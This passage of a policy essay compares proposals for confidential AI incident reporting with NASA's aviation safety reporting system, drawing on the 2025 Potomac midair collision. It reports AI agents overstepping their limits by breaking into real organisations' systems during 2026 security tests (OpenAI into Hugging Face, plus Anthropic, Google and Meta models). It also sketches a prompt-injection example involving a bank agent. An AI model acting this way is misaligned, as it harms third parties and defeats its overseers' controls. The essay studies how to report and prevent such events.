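They also point out that the FAA runs some of its other voluntary programmes in partnership with labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry. The lack of unions also matters for a scheme like ASRS, because pilots first heard that they could trust NASA largely from their own unions and associations. NIST's years of writing standards with companies would help it win over managers, but it has no obvious way to reach their engineers.

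## How reporters would be protected

Under ASRS, NASA removes pilots' names from their reports, and the FAA waives fines and suspensions for most inadvertent violations. Neither agency promises protection from employers, though an airline would find it hard to punish a pilot for a report it couldn't trace. An AI engineer would want the same two protections, and probably a promise that their employer wouldn't punish them for reporting. An AI company would also worry about lawsuits and bad press.

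| | Confidentiality | Relief from penalties | Protection from employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | NASA removes names and destroys the originals | The FAA waives fines and suspensions, with exceptions | None, apart from confidentiality |
| Shrishak | No identifying details in the public database | Limited immunity from fines | None, apart from confidentiality |
| Croxton and colleagues (AIIRH) | Contributors may reveal their identity to the hub's staff alone | Unspecified steps to minimise retribution | Whistleblower protection |
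| Dixon and Frase (CSET) | Not among the recommendations | Not among the recommendations | Not among the recommendations |
| Shaffer Shane (CLTR) | Not among the recommendations | Not among the recommendations | Not among the recommendations |

### Confidential from whom?

Shrishak's version of confidentiality is close to NASA's, with a host that removes the reporter's details once it has issued proof of submission.

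For AIIRH, Croxton and colleagues want a guarantee that only government agencies could see sensitive details of AI systems. This would protect companies from competitors and the press, whereas ASRS protects pilots mainly from a government agency. The hub's staff could share credible threats with the leaders of the Departments of Commerce, Homeland Security and Defense. They might also pass incidents to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), both of which take companies to court.

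AIIRH's staff would share incidents "as relevant", and a company couldn't know beforehand which incidents they would consider relevant. NASA also passes on some reports with the names attached, but it publishes a rule that limits these to crimes and accidents, so a pilot can check it before filing a report.

Suppose a company tells the hub that its tutoring chatbot discusses self-harm with teenagers far more often than its published safety tests suggest. The FTC acts against companies that deceive consumers, and the company would have come close to admitting that it did so. Hiding the sender's name wouldn't protect the company, because the product identifies it. The FAA, by contrast, has promised not to ask NASA for ASRS reports and generally can't use them as evidence.

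Croxton and colleagues would exclude whistleblower cases from their steps to minimise retribution, presumably because a company that kept quiet deserves no leniency. This sensible exclusion becomes hard to apply when a whistleblower and the company both report the same event. If an engineer reports it to the hub on Monday and the company reports it on Thursday, the staff would have to decide whether the company's report was voluntary. A pilot gets the ASRS waiver only by reporting within a fixed number of days, and AIIRH would need a similar rule.

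In the later version of the proposal, Robusto no longer mentions the Justice Department or the FTC, but doesn't rule out sharing reports with them. Robusto rightly argues that an act of Congress would allow strict confidentiality guarantees. Without one, the hub would have to rely on the general exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can ask a federal agency for its records. Those exemptions protect a lot of confidential business information, but a company's lawyers would much prefer a statute that explicitly covers incident reports. California's SB 53 explicitly exempts critical safety incident reports from the state's public records law.

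CSET's proposal is mostly about duties. Dixon and Frase want companies to report to an outside body in order to "promote transparency and accountability". Neither their 2024 recommendations nor those in CSET's 2025 follow-up include any protection for the people who report. This omission matters mainly for the voluntary channel, because a company that must report a death doesn't need a reward for doing so. Dixon and Frase say the voluntary channel should have clear guidelines and policies, which could include protection, but CSET leaves others to write them.

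Shaffer Shane would start with the government's own AI systems. A civil servant who reports that a system has wrongly stopped people's benefits doesn't risk a fine, but the department risks bad publicity, because Britain's Freedom of Information Act covers DSIT, which would receive the report. If ministers wanted candid reports from other departments, they would have to decide in advance what DSIT would release.

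### Relief from penalties

Shrishak asks for "limited immunity from fines", but the passages that Stein-Perlman and colleagues quote don't specify the limits. The FAA's limits won't transfer easily to companies. Its waiver covers only inadvertent violations, a test that is easy to apply to a pilot who misheard a controller. At a company, managers might deliberately abolish a review, and a month later an engineer might forget to switch a safety filter back on, an error the review would have caught. A regulator would then have to decide whether the engineer's or the managers' state of mind counts as the company's.

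The FAA also denies the waiver to anyone it has found in violation during the previous five years. Most pilots can meet that condition, but a company with hundreds of millions of users might break some rule within weeks and then have no reason to report anything for the next five years. An AI regulator would do better to apply the limit only to repeats of the same failure.

Waiving penalties for reporters also requires an authority that can impose them. The EU has more to offer here than the United States because its AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for most breaches of a provider's duties. Under the Act, national authorities setting a fine are to consider whether the company itself notified them of the breach. This gives companies some reason to come forward, but they can't know how much leniency they will get. The Institute for Law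 & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* attributes under-reporting partly to uncertainty about what the duty to report covers, and calls for stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

The legal scholar Michael Chatzipanagiotis has argued for separating incident reporting from liability under the AI Act. European aviation law has protections of this kind, but the AI Act has no equivalent. Under Regulation 376/2014, member states must not bring proceedings over an unintentional breach that they learned of only through a report, though national criminal law can override this. Employers also must not penalise staff on the basis of a report. People lose these protections if they acted wilfully or showed a serious disregard for an obvious risk.

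The European aviation rules protect people who file compulsory reports as well as voluntary ones, so a government can require people to report and still promise not to punish them for what they say. CSET's proposal could therefore add protection without giving up its mandatory channel. However, voters might not accept this protection for large companies, since the aviation rules were written for individual pilots, mechanics and controllers.

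American agencies are asking for reports without offering much in exchange. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and testing, including notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. But a company's lawyers will know that voluntary guidance can't stop a state attorney general from suing.

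### What no regulator can waive

A pilot who strays into restricted airspace mainly risks action against their certificate, which the FAA can choose not to take. An AI company can lose far more in court than to a regulator. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI, alleging deceptive and unfair practices. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, later asked the court to temporarily halt the development of ChatGPT. In the request, he cited an incident in which OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, according to ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026). The case shows how quickly an incident can end up in a lawsuit about something broader, though it doesn't show that a confidential report would leak, because the incident was already public.

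ASRS handles this risk partly by returning the identification strip, which leaves NASA with no name to give to a lawyer. A host for AI reports could do the same, but a lawyer could still ask the company for its copy of the report and the emails staff wrote while preparing it.

Congress could close that gap with a statutory privilege, a rule that keeps certain documents out of court. It created one for the material that hospitals prepare for Patient Safety Organizations in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, five years after the National Academies asked for similar protection. The 2022 law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure goes further. Nobody may use reports made under it, or drafts written solely to prepare them, as evidence or demand them from the other side in a lawsuit. Nobody may sue a company for filing a report, and governments generally may not use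 information obtained only through a report to punish the company that sent it. These protections also cover voluntary reports.

Croxton and colleagues use the 2022 law only to estimate what AIIRH would cost, although the law's protections for reporters would have filled the largest gap in their proposal.

A privilege like this covers the report but not the facts in it. Someone harmed by an AI system could still demand the logs, test results and emails that exist regardless of the report. Without this limit, a company could hide a fault by reporting it. The injured person would lose access to the company's frank analysis of what went wrong, but in many cases the company wouldn't have written that analysis without the promise of confidentiality. This seems a reasonable trade for near misses, where there is nobody to compensate, but it is harder to defend for deaths.

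Immunity may also be hard to get through a legislature. Justin Philip Flores, a reader commenting on CircleID's article about ASRS and AI, thought lawmakers would be reluctant to offer it to AI companies after a summer of containment failures. The 2022 law only partly answers his objection. Congress wrote it mainly for hospitals, pipelines and other organisations that criminals had attacked, whereas an AI company whose agent breaks into someone else's network looks more like the attacker.

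No statute can protect a company from bad publicity. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) describes a study by the security company Manifold of 59 publicly reported incidents in which AI agents did harmful things that their operators hadn't intended. Companies took a median of 70 days to disclose an incident. Only 24% of incidents had a full account of the root cause, and only 12% had the exact model and version. Manifold could only count incidents that had become public, so the industry's full record is probably worse. The missing details are the ones other developers would most want, which is the best argument for letting companies report them confidentially.

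### A hundred thousand pilots and six developers

ASRS's promise of anonymity depends on there being many pilots. Suppose one of 100,000 airline pilots sends NASA a report, and each detail left in the published version fits one pilot in ten. The aircraft type narrows the possible reporters to 10,000, the region to 1,000 and the kind of route to 100. A reader who combines all three details still has only a 1% chance of guessing the reporter.

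Suppose only six companies could have trained the model described in an AI report. If the published version mentions that the model was writing software for business customers, a reader may be able to narrow the candidates to three. A reference to an outside testing contractor might leave one. If each detail halves the number of candidates, three details are enough to identify one company out of six, while identifying one pilot out of 100,000 takes about 17.

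The numbers are only illustrative, but NASA's analysts already face the same difficulty when a report involves a rare aircraft at a small airport. Nearly every report about the most advanced AI models involves a similarly rare system. The system card and the model card, two of the documents on CSET's list, would normally name the product.

Some people will also know about the incident already. If an AI agent breaks into another organisation's network, that organisation may recognise the incident from a few lines of a public report. OpenAI names the organisations affected by its agents only if they agree, and otherwise publishes a general account, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*. That protects the affected organisation but not OpenAI, whereas ASRS protects both the reporter and the other parties involved.

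The host could protect reporters by delaying publication until the company had withdrawn the model, or until other developers had reported something similar. But developers replace their models every few months, so a report published a year later may describe a system that nobody uses.

The host could also publish only totals and patterns. If there were six developers and the host said nothing about a type of failure until three had reported it, an outsider reading the published total would think there was a 50% chance that any given developer was involved, compared with about 17% after a single anonymous report. Aggregation therefore makes each company look more suspect, although none is embarrassed alone. California will soon test this approach with a small group of companies, since SB 53 covers few developers. From 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary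 of critical safety incidents, with the information anonymised and aggregated.

Brundage and colleagues, in a 2020 passage that Stein-Perlman and colleagues reproduce, separate whether an incident is public from whether it is anonymous. They suggest that an incident could be "privately known and transparent", which presumably means that only a closed group hears of it and that the group learns the company's name. For frontier developers, this looks more honest than a promise of anonymity that the host can't keep. Banks and network operators warn one another about attacks in much the same way. The drawback is that everyone outside the group learns nothing, including researchers and smaller companies that could make the same mistake.

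De-identification should work much better for organisations that use AI than for those that build the most advanced models. Thousands of banks, hospitals and software firms run AI agents, so a report from "a medium-sized hospital" could have come from any of hundreds. A host could offer those organisations something close to ASRS's anonymity while telling frontier developers that it can only limit who reads their reports.

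### Engineers and their employers

An engineer's anonymity is even weaker inside the company. Perhaps only five people had access to the system that failed, and their manager knows all of them. Even if the organisation running the reporting system withholds the engineer's name, as NASA withholds pilots' names from the FAA, the manager could recognise the incident and work out who reported it. Engineers therefore need legal protection from their employers more than pilots do.

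Croxton and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI had used restrictive non-disparagement agreements, under which former staff promise not to criticise the company. They suggest copying California's SB 1047, a bill then before the legislature, which Governor Newsom later vetoed. It would have barred employers from stopping employees who wanted to disclose an AI incident to an appropriate government official, or retaliating against those who did. Robusto also refers to a "right to warn", a phrase from a June 2024 open letter by current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them weren't yet regulated.

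California's SB 53 deals with part of that problem. It forbids a frontier developer from gagging or punishing a covered employee who discloses information to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a colleague in a covered role with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

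1. The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.
2. The developer has broken the Act.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The largest developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

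These protections would help someone who believes that an employer is hiding a serious danger. They would do little for an engineer who mistakenly gave an AI agent internet access over a weekend and then found that nothing bad had happened. That engineer may not work on catastrophic risk, and the mistake broke no law and came nowhere near causing 50 deaths.

Federal law had no equivalent for AI workers when Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. His bill would cover employees who report a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the company had broken no law. It is broader than SB 53 in that it doesn't require a catastrophe, but it still wouldn't cover the Friday engineer.

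Whistleblower protection also addresses a different fear from ASRS. It stops an employer from punishing someone for reporting a mistake, but not for making it. A company could accept that an engineer was entitled to write to AIIRH and still dismiss them for setting the permissions wrongly. NASA's railway scheme, C3RS, is a better model here because the railroads that join promise not to discipline workers over the events they report. None of the four AI proposals includes such a promise from developers, though a company could make it without any new law by writing it into its staff policy.

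### SAFE

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) comes closest so far to a working test of these ideas. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, published a draft on 4 August 2026. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote the draft, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The foundation, which supports open-source software projects, is hosting the consultation.

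SAFE would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, look for controls that keep failing and recommend better ones. Members would agree to report when an AI system gets into someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it shouldn't. Joining is voluntary, but members would then have duties with deadlines:

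- They notify affected organisations as soon as possible, and customers within 72 hours of a credible exposure of data.
- They send SAFE a confidential report within four business days.
- They publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, where appropriate.
- They report on their repairs within 90 days.

SAFE's sponsors say they took the idea from ASRS, but they describe ASRS oddly. The Linux Foundation calls it a system for analysing and responding to "flight accidents", although NASA excludes accidents from ASRS. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), Justin Boitano of Nvidia said SAFE follows the NASA system, which he described as using flight-recorder data to help people investigate incidents. He compared the recorder with an AI agent's harness, the software around the model that can monitor everything the agent does. But flight recorders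 are used in accident investigation, which is the NTSB's job.

The mistake matters because the two institutions treat evidence in opposite ways. NASA destroys the original reports so that nobody can trace them. SAFE's members would preserve prompts, records of the agent's actions, permissions and credentials. They would be keeping the kind of evidence an investigator needs while also hoping for reports as candid as confidential ones.

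According to the unsigned newsletter of the technology company TinyFish, the draft states that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". TinyFish objects that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the records a company keeps to help others learn. The objection is right, though the extra risk is smaller than it sounds. American companies must already keep relevant evidence once they reasonably expect a lawsuit, as they usually would after breaking into another company's network. SAFE would add the most risk for near misses, where a company might otherwise have deleted the logs. Years later, a plaintiff could use those logs to show that the company had known about a weakness.

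TinyFish (2026) also compares SAFE with ASRS point by point, and notes that SAFE lists de-identification as a principle but hasn't yet put it into practice. The 30-day public report makes that principle harder to apply, because if a member publishes an account of its own incident, readers will easily match it to an anonymous SAFE finding about the same failure. TinyFish overstates the contrast by calling the FAA's waiver "statutory" when it is agency policy. Still, pilots have relied on that policy for half a century, while SAFE's members have no promise from any regulator.

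There is also a dispute over who would hold the reports. The Linux Foundation says that SAFE should operate neutrally under independent governance, so that no single company or part of the industry controls its findings. TinyFish counters that reports would go to the alliance itself. Gabriel Accascina, the pilot who wrote CircleID's article, is more sympathetic to SAFE but similarly complains that it has no public institution in the role NASA plays for ASRS and would admit governments only as "non-controlling observers". He wants public institutions such as the OECD to help define SAFE's categories and distribute its lessons, though he doesn't want an intergovernmental body to run it. He also proposes that reports be confidential and lessons public by default, with narrow, time-limited exceptions, because he thinks a company shouldn't be the only judge of whether publication is safe.

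SAFE's backers are relying on security teams' habit of sharing information about attacks instead of on legal protection. Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but the companies with the most to report hadn't joined, which weakens that evidence. Cybersecurity Dive points out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belongs to the alliance. Congress also supported the habit in 2015 by protecting companies from lawsuits over sharing information about cyber threats in approved ways, but much of what SAFE wants, such as an account of why a company's own safeguards failed, may fall outside that protection.

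The draft has support from people who deal with these incidents. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said near misses would be the most valuable reports, because nobody publishes accounts of agents that probed a boundary and failed. He said existing schemes for software flaws don't suit such cases, since there is often no patch to issue. The Linux Foundation suggests that SAFE could publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings. These could partly solve the problem of six developers, because SAFE could use a detection rule to warn everyone about a type of failure without describing what happened at the company that suffered it.

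An employee who reported to SAFE without permission would be in a worse position than one who reported to AIIRH. SB 53 protects disclosures to the attorney general or a federal authority, which would include a hub at NIST, but it doesn't mention private exchanges. The same gap would affect Shrishak's trusted third party if it were a charity.

In early September 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed SAFE as a current request for comments, so its drafters could still change it. They can't create a legal privilege or bind a regulator, but they could ask members to agree by contract not to use one another's reports in court. Hugging Face, which helped write the draft after OpenAI's models had broken into its systems, would by signing give up evidence it might otherwise use in court, though the agreement wouldn't bind its customers.

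## What would be done with the reports

When NASA's analysts find a hazard in an ASRS report, they can publish the account without names and alert whoever can fix the hazard, but they can't order anyone to act. Shrishak's near-miss database would work much the same way, since he wants developers to learn from one another's de-identified reports. ARI, CSET and CLTR each want more done with each report.

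### Who would see the hub's data

Croxton and colleagues want AIIRH's staff to analyse incidents as well as collect them. They point out that the CVE list contains no analysis, and that the National Vulnerability Database applies only traditional cybersecurity metrics, which would be little use in assessing a biased hiring tool. The staff would look for patterns across many kinds of harm and build a shared taxonomy of AI incidents. Federal agencies could then respond with standards, guidance, notifications or new rules.

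Staff would also follow up credible threats. If they wanted to ask a reporter questions months later, the hub would have to keep contact details longer than NASA does, and a leak would do more damage.

The government would see the most detail, and the public would usually see less. Contributors might get better access than the public, perhaps even in real time, if they let the hub share their own reports with other contributors, at least in redacted, anonymous form.

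Suppose a bank discovers that hidden instructions in a customer's email can make its AI agent reveal account details. If the bank opts out of sharing its report with other contributors, the government still has the report, but other banks don't learn about the attack. If another contributor later finds a second way to manipulate the same agent, the bank hears about it only when the public does. Opting out therefore does the most harm to companies with serious weaknesses, which have the strongest reasons both to keep quiet and to want warnings. The redacted version is meant for these companies, but removing details won't conceal the identity of a developer with only five competitors.

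The hub could also give access to the wrong people. Anyone could report to it, and Croxton and colleagues don't say how useful a report must be to earn access. Someone planning an attack could file a trivial report and receive a current list of methods that work. The hub would have to vet contributors before showing them anything sensitive. ASRS has less need to vet contributors because it offers everyone the same public database.

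### Investigators and recorders

Dixon and Frase want an independent agency to find the root causes of significant AI incidents and recommend safety rules. They leave the meaning of "significant" to whoever writes the classification system. They also want the law to require developers to build systems that investigators can examine. They suggest exploring automatic recorders, which might capture a system's surroundings or a "snapshot" of the model's technical data during an incident.

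The 2025 midair collision over the Potomac River shows what recorders add to testimony. On the evening of 29 January, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a PSA Airlines jet collided about half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. It was the deadliest American aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

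In the accident covered by the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the helicopter was above the maximum altitude for its route. Investigators concluded that its instruments had probably shown the crew an altitude about 100 feet too low, because small errors that the design allowed had added up. Had the crew survived, they could honestly have told NASA that they were below the limit. Recorded flight data helped investigators establish the actual altitude.

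The recordings also had gaps. The helicopter's instructor pilot told the controller that he had the jet in sight, but the NTSB concluded that he was probably looking at a different plane. Nothing on board recorded what he was looking at, so only he could have confirmed which plane he saw.

For an AI agent, a useful snapshot would include the exact version of the model, the instructions and documents it was using, its permissions and a log of its actions. Investigators could then run the model again without one of the documents, to see whether it still misbehaved. They would need to do this many times, because a model's output is usually partly random. They still wouldn't find out why an engineer had given the agent those permissions. Dixon and Frase accept that recorders can only supplement reports.

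They also expect companies to object that recorders would expose proprietary data and create security problems. They say these concerns need thorough attention but don't offer a solution. The objection is stronger for AI than for aircraft, because anyone who stole a full copy of a model could run it, while a flight recorder doesn't hold enough information to build a plane. An AI system's log might also contain a patient's medical history or a client's legal documents.

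As a compromise, the company could keep the snapshot and send the agency only a hash, a short digital fingerprint that no longer matches if someone alters the file. After a serious incident, investigators could examine the snapshot on the company's premises. The hash would expose tampering, but it wouldn't help if the company had recorded the wrong things.

Aviation has had that problem too. Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close, and flight recorders capture nearly all of these instructions. But the system gives none to a plane descending below 900 feet, partly to avoid false alarms, and the jet was below that height. Reagan National had 13.9 instructions per 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7, so it would have looked safer than average on this measure. An AI recorder that ran only when a safety filter blocked something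 would similarly miss whatever got past the filter.

An investigation agency can issue recommendations before it finishes its final report. The NTSB took a year to complete its report on the January 2025 midair collision near Reagan National Airport, but it issued urgent recommendations on 11 March 2025. Three days later, the FAA removed a section of a nearby helicopter route from its charts. An agency investigating AI incidents would also need to publish early, since a developer might replace the model within a year.

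But the NTSB can't force anyone to follow its recommendations. It had long urged the FAA to require cockpit equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. In November 2024 the FAA said it would not add to its existing requirements. In the NTSB's simulation, such equipment warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision, about 40 seconds earlier than the system they had. CSET's proposed agency would also depend on others to act on its advice.

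### Early warning and emergency powers

Shaffer Shane wants regulators to use incident reports to learn how AI causes harm in practice and adjust their approach where needed, and wants the government to use them to coordinate its response to major incidents. Early warnings of larger harms would go to the AI Safety Institute and the Central AI Risk Function, a government team that assesses such risks.

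In a second report, published in September 2025, CLTR argued that the British government lacked the powers to intervene in a crisis and that AI companies' voluntary commitments were a fragile safeguard. According to Gevao, CLTR wanted the planned AI bill to let the government obtain information from companies, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. It also wanted regular exercises with leading AI companies and based its plan on Britain's approach to biological security. TIME gave the disruption of critical infrastructure and a terrorist attack as examples of the disasters CLTR had in mind.

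Parliament had not yet granted such a power in the summer of 2026. In a PoliticsHome article, the proposer of a "kill-switch" amendment to the Cybersecurity and Resilience Bill was still encouraging the House of Lords to take it up that autumn.

CLTR would let the government cut off a product that millions of people use, which is further from ASRS than any other part of the four groups' plans. NASA, which runs ASRS, can't make an airport repaint a taxiway. The power to cut off a product could be essential if a report described an attack in progress, but it could also make companies more careful about what they volunteer. CLTR would partly solve this problem by requiring companies to report serious incidents, but the government would still need their goodwill to hear about near misses.

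### Why more reports may mean fewer events

Monitoring would be more useful if the government could tell whether a problem was growing. Voluntary reports can't show this, because the number of reports depends on two things at once:

reports = events × share of events reported

Suppose AI agents exceed their permissions 1,000 times in one year and companies report 5% of these events. The host receives 50 reports. The next year there are 800 events, but companies trust the system more and report 10% of them, so the host receives 80. Reports rise by 60% even though events fall by 20%.

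The host sees only that reports rose from 50 to 80. The second figure could equally come from 1,600 events with 5% reported, which would mean the problem had grown by 60%. A reporting scheme that people trust can therefore make an industry look more dangerous by drawing more reports. The federal agency that collects voluntary reports from American hospitals warns that its data can't show how common any kind of event is, as Dixon and Frase note.

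Companies that report incidents may differ from those that don't, and collecting more reports doesn't correct for this. The organization running the reporting system needs a separate count of the same events, as New York's health officials had for hospital patients. At Reagan National, the NTSB could compare several kinds of report with radar data. The rows below cover different periods and define a close encounter differently, so they allow only a rough comparison.

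| Source | Period | Close encounters between planes and helicopters | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | 1988–2024 | 33 | 0.9 |
| Voluntary reports through airlines' programmes | February 2020–October 2024 | 85 | 17.9 |
| Voluntary reports from controllers | January 2011–August 2023 | 26 | 2.1 |
| Mandatory reports from controllers | March 2013–March 2024 | 90 | 8.2 |
| Radar: within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021–December 2024 | 15,214 | about 4,680 |

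The radar events made up 1.6% of the 944,179 airline operations in that period. Most weren't near-collisions, and in many of them the pilots may have had each other in sight and kept apart safely, which radar can't show. By a stricter count, helicopters on two of the routes came within 500 feet of a plane 5.6 times a month, or about 67 times a year, which is still several times the number of reports. Some pilots may never have known how close the other aircraft was.

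The mandatory reports cast some doubt on CSET's argument that a legal duty brings in more information. Each year, controllers filed fewer than half as many mandatory reports as pilots filed voluntarily through their airlines. The two groups don't see the same events, which may explain some of the gap. But one air traffic safety specialist, who would speak to investigators only once her retirement was final, described several occasions when required reports weren't filed.

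### Were the ASRS reports among the 15,214?

The NTSB's count of 15,214 comes from radar, not from ASRS reports. It found the 33 ASRS reports in a separate search. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, caused some confusion in March 2025 when she said the data came from "a voluntary safety reporting system that FAA could have used any time", as FlightGlobal reported. She may have meant the FAA's data-sharing programme, which airlines join voluntarily and whose analysts produced the count.

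Michigan Public (2025) also used the FAA's own database of near-collisions in its coverage of the crash. The database had 30 records from around the airport, but the FAA had stopped adding to it in 2021 because of a software change.

The FAA had far fewer than 15,000 written warnings from pilots, and it had not used its radar data to count close encounters. NASA may have received more than 33 reports, since fewer than one in five enters its public database.

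The NTSB read the 13 relevant ASRS reports filed between 2010 and 2024. Pilots complained that controllers hadn't told them about nearby helicopters, and controllers described the difficulty of handling planes and helicopters at the same time. Some reports involved helicopters flying too high. All three problems contributed to the collision. One report, from July 2015, described a near miss between a helicopter and a plane circling to land on runway 33, the same approach the PSA jet was making.

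In April 2024 a pilot reported passing about 300 feet above a helicopter that no controller had mentioned, and suggested timing approaches to keep the two kinds of traffic apart. A radar count could have shown how close the aircraft came, but not that the crew had received no warning. Reports like this can't establish how often something happens, but one is enough to show that it can happen, and investigators can use several similar ones to decide where to look.

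### Why the helicopter route stayed open

The FAA's Air Traffic Organization, which runs American air traffic control, had access to ASRS and most of the other data. The NTSB concluded that the organization had several opportunities to identify the risk of a collision and failed to act on them. The NTSB's probable cause for the accident includes the FAA's failure to review the available data and to act on recommendations.

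Those recommendations came from the airport's own controllers. After a near miss in 2013 in the same area as the later collision, they formed a group to deal with helicopter traffic and proposed moving or closing the route. Members recalled that senior managers gave little explanation of why this didn't happen. The group also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including one where the aircraft later collided. The FAA refused because it uses that term for dangers on the ground.

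A better database would not have changed that refusal, because the warning and a specific remedy had already reached people who could act on them. The controllers had no way to make those people give a proper answer. The NTSB partly solves this problem by numbering its recommendations and publicly grading the responses. It recorded that the FAA's closure of the route went beyond what it had asked for. The host of an AI reporting system could set deadlines for responses to its alerts and publish a list of those still unanswered, leaving out the developer's name if the report was confidential. Neither ARI's memo nor CSET's recommendations would require anyone to answer a warning.

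The FAA's reviewers were also looking for the wrong thing, because they mostly checked whether anyone had broken the rules. An automated system flagged 874 potentially risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and staff classified none of them as a near midair collision. They didn't normally look for voluntary reports either. A state official could make the same mistake with California's SB 53 by checking whether each incident met the legal definition without asking why one kind of agent kept getting round its controls.

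There was also no agreed definition of when aircraft were "too close". Price (2026) explains in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that the NTSB formed a special data group after early estimates of close encounters conflicted. The NTSB has since asked the FAA to write an objective definition and publish a database of encounters that meet it. AI developers could similarly use their own logs to count, for instance, agents' attempts to exceed their permissions per million tasks. These counts would show whether the failures explained in the reports were becoming more common.

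The people best placed to fix a problem may not know they are contributing to it. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that their aircraft were setting off collision warnings in airliners, and one changed its procedures when it found out. The Army's near-miss system held no reports from the area, and pilots in the brigade concerned had filed no hazard reports of any kind in the year before the accident. Yet they told investigators they felt comfortable raising safety concerns with their superiors, so a lack of fear evidently isn't enough to make people report.

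The NTSB wants the FAA to notify everyone involved in a close encounter while the data still exist. In AI, a hospital might report that its chatbot had invented a dosage, but the company that built the underlying model might never hear about it. The reporting system's host would have to give the developer enough detail to find the fault without identifying the hospital.

This is also a reason not to give contributors better data than everyone else, as AIIRH plans to do. PSA Airlines studied its pilots' reports and took part in the FAA's data-sharing programme, but it couldn't see the radar data on close encounters and didn't identify a heightened risk of collision at the airport. The Army didn't take part in the programme. Under AIIRH's rules, an organisation that had never filed a report would also lack the better data, however much it needed the warning.

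CLTR's emergency powers wouldn't have helped either, because the route had been dangerous for years but was not an emergency on 28 January 2025. AI has recurring weaknesses of this kind, and *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a way to deal with those that threaten national security. Developers would write a "national security case" before deploying an advanced system and notify a government agency of incidents. The agency would then help change the developers' security and safety procedures.

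This would let the government fix a known weakness before it caused a crisis. But reports of failures would go to an agency with power over the company, much like the arrangement the FAA gave up in 1975 when it brought in NASA. A separate organization could collect the confidential reports and send the agency de-identified alerts. The FAA and NASA already divide the work this way, yet the helicopter route stayed open, so the agency would also need a legal duty to investigate each alert and explain its decision.

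## The 2026 breaches during AI security tests, traced through each proposal

Before releasing an advanced AI model, developers test how well it could carry out a cyberattack. In one common exercise, the model has to find a piece of information hidden on the network of a fictional company. In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google acknowledged that their models had entered the systems of real organisations during security tests. An outside firm, Irregular, had built or run the tests in every case. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had a near miss in its own testing that July.

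### When each organisation knew

| Event | When it happened | When the tester or developer learned of it | Whom it told | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one breach | January | August | The affected parties | 9 September |
| Anthropic, three breaches | From April | 24 July | Irregular and the affected organisations, from 27 July | 30 July |
| Google, three breaches | May | Late July, from Irregular | The affected companies and unnamed authorities | 18 September |
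| Meta, one breach | No date given | Probably late July, from Irregular | Not stated | 5 August |
| AISI, near miss | 25–28 July | 28 July | GitHub, a platform for sharing code, and others affected | 4 August |

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) gives dates for the first three breaches Anthropic found, and a longer assessment in September (Anthropic, 2026) adds the January breach. *Incident Report* (AISI, 2026) describes AISI's near miss. Google's dates come from *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026), and Meta's come from *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026). Only Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* mentions the authorities, and it doesn't say which ones Google told or when.

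OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents, and by the next day it had found three breaches. It told Irregular about them on 27 July. Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers in late July, presumably after hearing from Anthropic.

The eight breaches by Anthropic's, Google's and Meta's models had a common cause. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected. Irregular said the same problem caused the Meta and Google breaches. Meta blamed Irregular for the misconfiguration, while Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular and said both could have caught it. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on how the tests should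 run.

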